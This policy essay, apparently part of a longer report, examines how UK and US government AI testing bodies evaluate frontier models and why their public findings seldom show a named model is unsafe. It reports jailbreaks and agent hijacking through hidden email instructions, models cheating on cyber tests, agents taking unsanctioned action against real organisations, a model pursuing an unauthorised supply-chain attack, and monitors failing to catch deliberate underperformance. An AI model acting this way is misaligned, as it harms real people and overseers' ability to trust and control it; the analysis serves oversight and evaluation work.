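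Soon after the Mythos result, ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that AI models could increasingly do work that used to require rare expertise. According to Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*, they cited the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model and set out steps companies should take to protect themselves.

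So the ministers used the finding to warn potential victims. They could hardly have used it to oppose a general release, since Anthropic had already decided against one. A counter-case would have had to be against the limited release Anthropic chose, for instance on the grounds that the selected users might misuse the model or let somebody steal access to it. A score in a simulation doesn't show how likely either is.

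The institute probably came closest to a case that a model is unsafe in its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it evaluated a few weeks later. GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and only the second to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. In May, The New York Times reported that the institute's red team had also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. If that chatbot ran on GPT-5.5, as seems likely, the institute had evidence both that the model could do something dangerous and that its safeguards would not reliably prevent it.

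A critic would still have to show that the bypass gave access to the model's full ability, because giving hacking tips is not the same as carrying out a 32-step attack. Work that took a professional red team six hours might take an ordinary criminal weeks. OpenAI may also have fixed the fault soon afterwards, and without knowing whether it did, nobody could say how long the danger lasted.

The institute's most recent test followed a similar pattern. On 1 December 2026 it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten its most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing at the prices customers pay. Staff had expected to use the test for months. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report, the model devised attack methods that the institute had not seen in earlier tests.

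The price is useful evidence of who could afford such an attack. Almost any criminal could pay $50 to beat a test, whereas a cost of $500,000 would mostly raise concerns about foreign governments.

OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version, and that the released model had stricter safeguards against dangerous cyber help and an extra review for anyone wanting wider access. This is a fair reply. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, also pointed out that the tested models lacked the safeguards of the public ones. But it still thought that some British business networks might now be at risk, and it urged organisations to reassess their defences at once. As in April, officials advised possible victims rather than the developer.

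The scores in all these tests have other weaknesses. In July the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a short cut through a test may score well without having the skill the test was meant to measure, although the cheating may itself be worrying. The institute has also found that models do better when testers allow them more computing power, so its earlier scores may be too low. An error in that direction favours the developer, so a critic who relied on those scores would be understating the case that a model is unsafe.

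### When the test itself went wrong

In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that during one of its own routine cyber tests, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own over many steps) had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an inquiry into why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software or services they already trust).

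The incident is a different kind of evidence from the earlier test scores, which showed what models could do when somebody asked them to attack a target. This time, agents acted without permission, and the targets were real. Developers often dismiss alarming behaviour in tests because the scenario was artificial, but in this case the consequences, at least, were real.

That still leaves some doubt about evaluation awareness. During a hacking exercise, a model might mistake real organisations for part of the exercise. Anthropic could argue that this was a mistake about the rules of a test, and that a customer who asks the model to tidy a spreadsheet will never see anything similar. That excuse would be weaker for an agent that security companies use for authorised hacking, because they need it to tell permitted targets from forbidden ones.

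The incident also showed a weakness in the institute's own security, since a secure test environment should have kept the agents away from real targets. At the start of October the institute described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. A critic using the incident as evidence against Mythos 5 would have to separate the model's contribution from the test environment's, and would need to know how often such behaviour happens, because one incident could come from ten attempts or ten thousand.

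The institute has done some work on frequency, but for a different model. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The public therefore has evidence of a real incident involving an Anthropic model and a comparison of OpenAI models in simulations. A strong counter-case would include both kinds of evidence about the same model.

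### What happens to the faults

When the institute's red team finds a way past a model's safeguards, it tells the company. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told The New York Times that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us" and work with the institute to strengthen their systems. The institute has described voluntary work of this kind with Anthropic and OpenAI. The newspaper also reported that the institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

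The government says the aim is to fix faults before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in DSIT's announcement of the Trends Report that the institute would "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". There is some reason to think this happens, since AISI attributes recent progress in safeguards partly to companies finding and repairing universal jailbreaks faster, and partly to new layers of training and monitoring. But no public list shows which faults the institute reported, or whether developers fixed each one before release, later, or not at all.

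The British institute tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI released the model with stricter safeguards. The testing may have prompted those safeguards, but OpenAI might equally have planned them from the beginning. Neither OpenAI's reply nor the institute's result shows which explanation is correct.

There is no clear public example of the institute's findings delaying a release. Anthropic announced that it was holding back Mythos Preview before the institute published anything about it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before the institute's result came out. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a six-week delay to improve safety. The delay was to the next stage of developing a model, not to a release, and he presented it as the company's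 own decision. The institute may have caused delays in private, since a company that needs another week to repair a fault has little reason to announce it.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute's clearest argument about danger is in a four-page letter from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, to Burnham. The letter, which the government published on 30 November, is about AI systems increasingly doing AI research themselves.

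The argument starts from how AI companies now work, as described in AISI's *Technical primer*, published the same day. AI agents write code and run experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Better AI can do more of this research, which in turn produces better AI. If people eventually dropped out of the process altogether, it would become what researchers call recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the directors' view that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

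Inc. Russia (2026) reports the figures behind this premise. In August 2026, Claude models did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. AI was substantially involved in more than 90% of the company's research, though the company had not yet seen AI develop a new model without people. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour workdays each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. By September, the agents' work would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

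The next premise is that agents could soon write more code and run more experiments than people can check. Companies would then have to use other AI systems to check the work, and a fault that those systems missed could affect how the next model is built. This could happen even without recursive self-improvement, while people are still nominally in charge but can't examine most of what they approve.

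The directors also wrote that the available safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". According to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a summary of a German news report, the directors added that no known method fully ensures that models always act as their developers intend.

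Finally, outsiders may learn about problems too late. Inc. Russia reports that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. A government that focuses on public releases would miss what those models did inside the company.

According to The Straits Times, the directors concluded that the abilities of AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" unless something changes, and that the harm might be serious. They called themselves "highly uncertain". Shortages of computing power or training data might slow progress, as might models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. The directors proposed a fairly modest response, in which the institute would draft voluntary standards for monitoring advanced models, for openness about automated research and for managing risk.

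### How strong is the argument?

The institute has its own evidence that capabilities are growing quickly. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute first found that the length of cyber task a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Task length grows about 2.8 times a year if it doubles every eight months, and about 5.3 times if it doubles every five.

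AISI also has some evidence that oversight is becoming harder. For the Trends Report, staff instructed models to do badly on purpose and then tried to detect it, either by reading what the models wrote or by looking for signs of deception in their internal activity. The second method worked well on small models at every level of difficulty, but both methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. AISI suggests that monitors may have trouble telling deliberate failure from genuine mistakes, which are more common on hard tasks.

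But the premise that AI is taking over AI research depends heavily on figures from the companies. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* shows that the 26% comes from Anthropic's own reporting. Inc. Russia says the institute acknowledged that many of the statistics were developers' internal estimates. Companies might exaggerate such figures to impress investors or understate them to avoid regulation, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they have.

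The OpenAI figures would be hard to interpret even if they were perfectly accurate, because they measure how much work agents do, not how much that work achieves. An agent that runs a pointless experiment for eight hours adds a full working day to the total without improving the next model. Similarly, spending twice the researchers' pay on agents shows that OpenAI finds them worth using, but not that they have doubled the speed of research.

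Better evidence would measure the speed of progress and estimate how much of it AI caused. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to do this at Anthropic in October 2026. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, summarised the results in a letter to a parliamentary committee. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the acceleration. This supports the directors' premise more directly than a count of agent hours does, though METR also worked from data and documents that Anthropic supplied.

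One objection is that AI will also speed up safety research. If agents can do six days of research for every day a person works, some of that time could go into better monitoring. The directors' concern about AI systems checking each other is a partial answer, because more monitoring doesn't help much if the monitors all miss the same problems. It is still unclear whether safety research will keep pace with other research, and the word "could" in the conclusion allows for either outcome.

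In the terms of the previous section, the directors' claim about safety techniques is an undercutting defeater for any future safety case that relies on today's techniques to control a much stronger model. A developer who makes such a case now has to explain why the institute is wrong. The doubt is serious, but the letter doesn't oblige any particular company to answer it.

### Which parts are missing

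The following table sets the institute's main publications against the parts of a counter-case.

| Publication | Model | Use and setting | Limit on harm | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's trends report, December 2025 | More than 30 systems, none singled out | Several kinds of misuse, and loss of control | None | Abilities are growing quickly and every safeguard tested can be bypassed |
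| Mythos Preview evaluation, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking puzzles and simulated attacks | None reported | The model is much better at attacks than earlier ones |
| Incident report and inquiry, August and October 2026 | Mythos 5 | A cyber test that reached real targets | None reported | The model acted without permission |
| GPT-6.2 Astra test, December 2026 | A pre-release version without the public safeguards | The institute's hardest cyber test | None reported | The model is a large step up in ability |
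| de Zoete and Burnikell's letter, November 2026 | None | Automated research inside AI companies | None | AI may advance faster than people can control it |

The British institute, AISI, never states how much harm is too much. This is probably deliberate, because deciding how much danger the public should accept is a political choice, and the institute's founders never gave it that job. But it could use limits set by developers, since it says it already assesses models against developers' own risk thresholds in chemistry and biology. If a model crossed one of those thresholds without the protections its developer had promised, the institute could report that without judging how much risk is acceptable.

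The institute may well have told companies in private that a model was unsafe. Taken together, its confidential reports might contain most of a counter-case, including the model's name and version, its safeguards and the developer's own threshold. The public versions omit much of what readers would need to connect a test result to a decision about release.

### Quiet repair or a public verdict

The best argument for private reporting is that it gets vulnerabilities fixed. If the institute published a working bypass, criminals could use it the same day, while the company might need weeks to fix it. Telling the company first avoids this, and companies are more likely to give testers access if they don't expect public condemnation afterwards. Davies's account suggests that companies do act on what they learn from testers. According to Transformer, Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology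 officer, told reporters that the improvement in safeguards was "a really positive story".

The evidence that private reporting caused the improvement is weaker than it might look. The rise from minutes to hours, which DSIT described as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between generations of models, is a comparison of two unnamed systems. AISI stresses that progress has been much more limited for some systems and for misuse outside biology. In its latest tests, basic, widely available attacks still worked on some systems. If the institute had privately told the companies that made those systems about the weaknesses, that was not enough to make them do the work needed to fix them.

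Keeping the companies anonymous matters because AISI thinks the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts in, and it found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. A company that invests heavily in safeguards therefore deserves some advantage over one that doesn't, but customers can't favor it while the institute keeps both names secret. Publishing the names would probably do more to get the careless company to improve its safeguards than another confidential report.

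Privately warning the developer of an open-weight model is also useful only before release, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. If the developer ignores the warning, telling the public after release at least gives possible victims time to prepare.

Secrecy also makes it hard for Parliament to judge what the companies are doing. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that its July request for a meeting with the institute was still unconfirmed after almost two months. Its successor had a similar problem with METR's study of Anthropic, which Anthropic had redacted to protect commercial secrets. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied that MPs "must have access to evidence that allows us to judge the risks" and asked to see the full version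 in confidence.

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release but published the result two weeks after the release. Anyone who thought the result was a reason to hold the model back learned of it when the model was already on sale. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as Prime Minister, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The institute now does some of the testing, but the company often sees the results before anyone else and decides what to do about them.

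The two approaches can be combined to some extent. Software security researchers commonly report a flaw to the maker, allow time for a repair and then publish. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre have looked at how far this could work for AI safeguards. The institute could publish the name of a model, the hours its testers needed and whether the developer had fixed the fault, and still keep the method secret. The six-hour result for ChatGPT is already public in roughly this form, but without the information about the repair.

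Even a name alone can help attackers by showing them where to look. For the same article, The New York Times agreed not to name another chatbot that the red team had persuaded to explain how to make a biological weapon. That seems right while the flaw is unfixed. Permanent secrecy about the system that took 10 minutes to break is harder to justify, because the weakness was public before the institute used it and the company has had at least a year since the test to fix it.

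## What has the American centre published, and about whose models?

The American centre appears to have published seven evaluations of named models, five on Chinese models and two on American ones. The evaluations of American models date from late 2024, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute and worked jointly with its British counterpart. They covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both of which were already on sale when the reports came out. Staff tested each model's abilities in biology, cyberattack and software development, and also tried to get past Claude's safeguards. They called the results preliminary and did not say in either report whether the model was safe enough to release.

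### The DeepSeek report

On 30 September 2025 the centre published a much more critical report on DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. Staff used 19 public and private benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

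Two of the tests bear directly on safety. In the first, staff tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in something the agent would read, such as an email, so that it would obey them instead of its user. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' passwords.

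The other test measured compliance with harmful requests. When staff used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The rest of the report is about competition. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average for similar performance. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, and their downloads had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

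The centre concluded that growing use of these models "may pose a risk" to software developers, consumers and American national security. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* adds that the researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they tested. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was less cautious in NIST's announcement, where he said the report showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

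### Was the comparison fair?

Eric Hartford wrote the angriest response, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford makes models with their refusals removed, so he has a stake in the argument. He called the report a political hit piece and pointed out that it contains no evidence of back doors or spyware in DeepSeek's models.

Hartford's most useful objection is that the centre blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own app and running a downloaded model at home, by counting downloads while warning about national security. The app sends data to servers in China, but the downloaded model doesn't. Hartford invites readers to run a model themselves and see that no data leaves the machine.

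That experiment wouldn't detect hijacking, though. An agent is useful because it can read email and act on it, and a malicious email reaches it wherever the model runs. Hartford accepts that anyone building a product should test for such weaknesses and add a second model to screen inputs and outputs. That is good advice, and a business that follows it is in less danger than the hijacking rate of a bare model suggests.

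Hartford also complains that the centre didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models such as Llama and Mistral. This is partly wrong, because the centre did compare it with gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. But one such model is too few to show whether the weakness was specific to DeepSeek or common to open-weight models. The centre later found, in July 2026, that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that staff tried. So, at least by 2026, publishing a model's weights did not make a result like DeepSeek's unavoidable.

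His objection to private benchmarks is weaker. Outsiders can't reproduce them, which is a real drawback, but keeping the questions private also stops developers from training their models on them. His complaint about political bias is stronger, because the centre tested whether models repeat Chinese government narratives but did not run a matching test for American ones.

The headline ratio, "12 times more likely", also doesn't show how often hijackers succeed. If they succeed against American agents 1% of the time, the ratio implies a 12% rate for DeepSeek's agents, but if they succeed 5% of the time, it implies 60%. A company with good monitoring might tolerate 12%, but it would be foolish to tolerate 60%.

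### Does it amount to a counter-case?

The report doesn't quite make the case that a model is unsafe, although one part comes close. It names its models, offers evidence that they are insecure and draws a conclusion about risk, which is more than the British institute has done in public for any single model. But it doesn't specify a use or a limit on harm, and much of its argument is about cost, benchmark scores and downloads, which aren't evidence that a model is unsafe.

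Some of the findings even support opposite conclusions about the risk. If the fear is that criminals will use DeepSeek's models, their weaker performance on cyber tasks is reassuring. The 94% figure adds less than it seems to, because a criminal who downloads one of these models, or gpt-oss, can remove its refusals altogether. Anyone arguing that DeepSeek should not have released its weights would need to show that the models give criminals dangerous help they couldn't easily get elsewhere, and the report's main comparisons don't address that.

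The hijacking result doesn't have this problem, because the victim is the user and even a fairly weak model can forward a password. Suppose the centre had argued only that a business should not let an unprotected R1-0528 agent with access to company accounts read email from strangers. It had already shown that attackers could hijack such agents, and what the agents did afterwards. To finish the counter-case, it would have needed to state an acceptable hijacking rate and show that ordinary defences, including Hartford's screening model, don't bring the rate below that level.

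That would be a counter-case against a way of using the model, and the report reads mainly as advice to customers. The centre had written only that the models may pose a risk, but politicians went further. In a letter to two White House officials, Senator Budd (2026) praised the centre's research for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

### The later evaluations

The centre did not repeat the security tests in its next two reports. In November 2025 it assessed Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results that December. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers the model's abilities, popularity and censorship. The censorship was heavy in Chinese and light in English. The report has no results on hijacking or harmful requests.

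NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, covers only the model's ability and price. The centre estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. The centre also found DeepSeek's model cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, so it did publish results that favoured a Chinese company.

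Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argue that three of the nine benchmarks produce most of the gap. One is private. The centre ran another on only part of its questions and estimated the rest, and it scored the third differently from the public leaderboard. The published scores partly support their argument, because V4 Pro came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on each of the other six. However, three of those six are mathematics tests that are too easy to separate the two models, which both scored 96% or more. The centre also says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. Brand and Lambert disagree with each other about how large the true gap is.

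For a counter-case, the lack of safety tests in the centre's report matters more than the size of the gap. Ten days after that report, outside researchers published a more serious finding about V4 Pro than the government had. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) reported in *Security Stress Test* that attackers with little skill got past the model's safeguards 98–100% of the time, on subjects including biological weapons and cyberattacks. One public jailbreak written for the previous model worked without any changes.

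In July the centre returned to the subject of safety with NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which put the model's cyber abilities level with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when staff used jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that called for working attacks on software flaws without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. The biology test didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so it can't show how much they would help anyone.

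For the safeguard tests, the centre downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with no added protection, but it tested the American models through their makers' services, with filters switched on. This is a fair comparison for a business choosing between hosting GLM-5.2 itself and paying for Opus 4.8, but a poor guide to how GLM-5.2 behaves in Z.ai's own service, which may also have filters. The centre warned that tests there might give different results.

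The centre's latest evaluation, conducted jointly with the British institute, covers Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot had offered the model as a service since 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. The two institutes published their results on the 23rd, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This is the only one of the centre's five evaluations of Chinese models that came out while the developer could still have kept the weights private.

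Staff gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at the British institute's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It got to step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack once. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, badly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in and told it to. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes added that the simulation has no defenders and was deliberately built with a route through.

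This evidence supports a counter-case better than anything in the DeepSeek report, because it shows both a dangerous ability and a failure of safeguards just before an irreversible decision. Moonshot could have replied that one success in ten against an undefended network isn't much. The institutes published the measurements but did not say whether Moonshot should go ahead.

### Seven reports and more than 40 evaluations

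| Published | Model | Safety tests besides dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, with the British institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Safeguards |
| December 2024, with the British institute | o1 | None |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Hijacking and harmful requests |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | None |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hijacking and harmful requests |
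| July 2026, with the British institute | Kimi K3 | Willingness to carry out cyberattacks |

The centre had published only the evaluations in the first five rows by 5 May 2026, when NIST announced that it had completed more than 40. NIST gave that figure while describing the centre's agreements with developers, all of them American, so it probably refers to American models. In that case, the centre had published at most two in 40. If the figure also includes Chinese models, it had published about one in eight. Either way, more than 30 evaluations have no public report, and most of those must concern American models.

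The count of 40 is rough because NIST doesn't explain what it counts as one evaluation. Some may be quick retests of the same model after a fix. NIST has also published an experiment in hijacking agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it ran the experiment to improve the test, and the centre chose that model partly because it resisted attacks well.

The centre's reports on Chinese models include scores for American models for comparison. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of writing software attacks, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. The centre had switched off the American developers' filters for this test. It also tested the safeguards of the public version of GPT-5.5. A critic arguing that GPT-5.5 is unsafe could therefore find evidence about both its abilities and its safeguards in this assessment.

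In October 2026 the company Scale AI released a 600-question chemistry test that it had developed with the centre, along with results for roughly 30 leading models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered questions even when they recognised that the questions could have a harmful use. By then the centre had stopped publishing evaluations, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, though it still issues guidance. In November it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things.

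### Faults in American products

The centre has found serious faults in American products. In July 2025 its staff tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and browse websites for its user. They found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a hijacking attack. This let them take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. The centre told OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day and described the episode publicly that September.

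Less than three weeks later, the centre published the DeepSeek report, in which a main criticism of the Chinese models was their vulnerability to hijacking. The two cases differ because OpenAI, unlike DeepSeek, could fix its product for every customer at once. Still, anyone who followed only the centre's evaluations would have concluded that hijacking was mostly a Chinese problem.

### Why the published reports are about Chinese models

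Access may explain much of the pattern. The centre downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and didn't need the developer's consent to test or criticise it. To test an unreleased American model, or one without its filters, the centre needs the developer's cooperation under a voluntary agreement. Criticising the model publicly could put that cooperation at risk.

American companies also publish weights, but the centre does not appear to have made any American open-weight model the subject of a report. The obvious candidate was gpt-oss, which the centre was already running as a comparison. Popularity was one of the centre's reasons for worrying about DeepSeek, and its own figures imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1. The centre reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a month after release, had a tenth as many downloads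 as R1 at the same stage and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

The centre's instructions explain this better. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and NIST presented the DeepSeek report as a response to that order. NIST's description of the centre's duties includes assessing American models but doesn't require it to publish the results. The timing also fits, since the centre published reports on two closed American models in 2024, before these instructions. The makers of those models had agreed to the tests, so a need for consent does not by itself rule out publication. But those reports were mild, and a developer might not have agreed to a harsh one.

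The two explanations make different predictions about open American models and closed Chinese ones. If access matters more, the centre should be as willing to publish hijacking and jailbreak results for gpt-oss or Google's Gemma 4 as for DeepSeek, and should have little to publish about a Chinese model that nobody can download. If the instructions matter more, it should be less willing to publish such results for the American models, and should report on Chinese models even when they are closed. The centre reported on Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be released, but this is only weak evidence for the instructions because Moonshot had already promised to publish the weights.

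The centre's own files would be better evidence, because they would show whether staff ever drafted a critical report on an American model, and whether the developer, the centre's managers or somebody higher in government stopped it. If staff never drafted one, the instructions would be the more likely cause, though staff might also not have asked because they expected a refusal. On the public evidence, the instructions probably determine which models the centre reports on, and easy access lets it publish harsh results without losing a partner.

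## What access do voluntary agreements give, and who can end it?

Government testers can download DeepSeek's models, but they can test a closed model before release only if its developer agrees, and the developer can withdraw that agreement. In September 2026 it became known that the White House could also interrupt this access, at least for British government testers.

### What the agreements cover

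In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to exchange research, experts and access to models, according to Britain's AI Security Institute. The American institute made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic later that year.

By May 2026 the American centre had renegotiated those two agreements to fit the Trump administration's instructions. A spokesperson told Axios that they were continuing under "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, records what the parties intend to do and usually isn't legally binding. On 5 May the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

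NIST says these agreements let government staff test models before and after release. Testing after release matters because developers keep changing their safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where specialists can use secret knowledge of, for example, weapons design. Staff from other agencies may take part. NIST says developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but it does not say the agreements require this.

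NIST also says the agreements support information sharing, voluntary product improvements, and the government's understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. The stated purposes do not include telling the public what the testers found.

Less is public about the British agreements. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) reports that the institute receives models from the major developers before deployment under voluntary agreements. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute's pre-release tests found dozens of vulnerabilities, citing its parent department's annual report.

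### What the public can't see

Neither government appears to have published the full text of its testing agreements. The table shows what official statements and published tests reveal about them.

| Question | American centre | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff test before release? | Yes | Yes, but not every model |
| Can they test after release? | Yes | They do in practice |
| Do they get versions with weaker safeguards? | Frequently | For at least some tests |
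| Can they test in classified settings? | Yes | Not public |
| Do they see models that the company hasn't released? | Some | Yes, shortly before release; otherwise not public |
| How long do they get? | Not public | Not public |
| Do they get training details? | Not public | Not public |
| Do they get the developer's safety case? | Not public | Not public |
| Can the developer review or delay publication? | Not public | Not public |

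The length of access may be the most important of the unknowns. A developer that hands over a model three days before launch has kept a promise of pre-release testing, and can truthfully announce that a government institute tested the model. Three days may be enough to run automated hacking tests, but probably not for a red team to develop a new attack, repeat it with several testers and check whether the fix works.

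The missing documents matter too, because a critic would want both the training details and the safety case. Staff at either institute may well see some of this material informally, since the British director says his staff talk to companies daily. But if the agreements don't require developers to share it, a developer can share reassuring documents freely and delay the others.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims as one of ten gaps in British safeguards. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But companies set different safety thresholds, and each judges whether its own systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

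### Who controls publication?

The public record does not show who may review, change or delay an institute's results before publication. NIST's announcement does not cover this, and neither do the British ministers' statements about access.

"Control" could mean several things, some of them harmless. A developer might have a right to see a draft and correct mistakes, which would probably improve a counter-case. It might be able to hold back a working attack until it has fixed the fault. It might be able to remove trade secrets, which seems reasonable unless the secret is how the company trained the model and the counter-case depends on it. Or it might have a veto. Even a limited right to delay could be decisive if the delay ran past the model's release date.

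The British institute's publications give some clues. It published its cyber results on Claude Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement, which *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) cites as a rare example of a government moving that fast. A long compulsory review would have made this difficult, unless it took place before the announcement. In August 2026 the institute named two American models in an unflattering report on AI agents that had gone beyond what testers allowed, so the developers either had no veto over that report or chose not to use one.

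These clues provide little evidence about harsher conclusions. A company might accept a high score on a hacking test, which also advertises its model's capability, but object strongly to a statement that it should have withheld the model. Anthropic's redactions to METR's study show that a developer can get some control in a private arrangement. There is no public evidence that either government accepted the same condition.

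Secrecy may be another obstacle for the American centre. Classified testing lets staff ask better questions about dangerous subjects, but they can't publish classified results unless the government clears them. The public might then get a conclusion without the evidence, or nothing. For a counter-case meant to persuade outsiders, an unclassified test of a less sensitive ability may be more useful than a better test that can't be discussed publicly.

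### Models that stay inside the company

The release date determines when pre-deployment testing happens. If a company uses a model only internally, there is no launch date to set a deadline for testing, and the company may never think to call the testers.

The American agreements have let the centre test some unreleased models, though some of these may have been waiting for launch. NIST doesn't say that developers must report every strong internal model, so there may be some that the centre doesn't know about and can't ask to see.

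In Britain, the Commons committee listed weak controls on internal use, training and containment among its ten gaps. The institute's directors raised the same problem in their November letter. The response so far has been voluntary. The Prime Minister offered companies the institute's help and asked them to be transparent, according to 10 Downing Street. A panel advising the governor of California has recommended going further and requiring developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

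A counter-case against a company's internal use of a model would need unusual evidence. Suppose a company lets an agent edit the code that trains its next model. The danger depends on the agent's abilities, which systems it can reach, who checks its changes and how quickly somebody could stop it. An institute with ordinary remote access to the model could test its abilities but would learn almost nothing about the rest. For that, it would need the company's permission settings, logs of what the agent had done and probably some time on site. No public description of either country's agreements mentions such access.

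A limited release falls in between. When a company gives a model to a few dozen chosen partners, the public can't try it, but the partners' customers may be exposed to the model's mistakes. The British institute lost access to a release of this kind in September 2026.

### How Britain lost access to a model

The dispute began in June, when President Trump signed an executive order under which developers would voluntarily share new models with the US government 30 days before a wider release. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the order said the process would not become a licensing regime.

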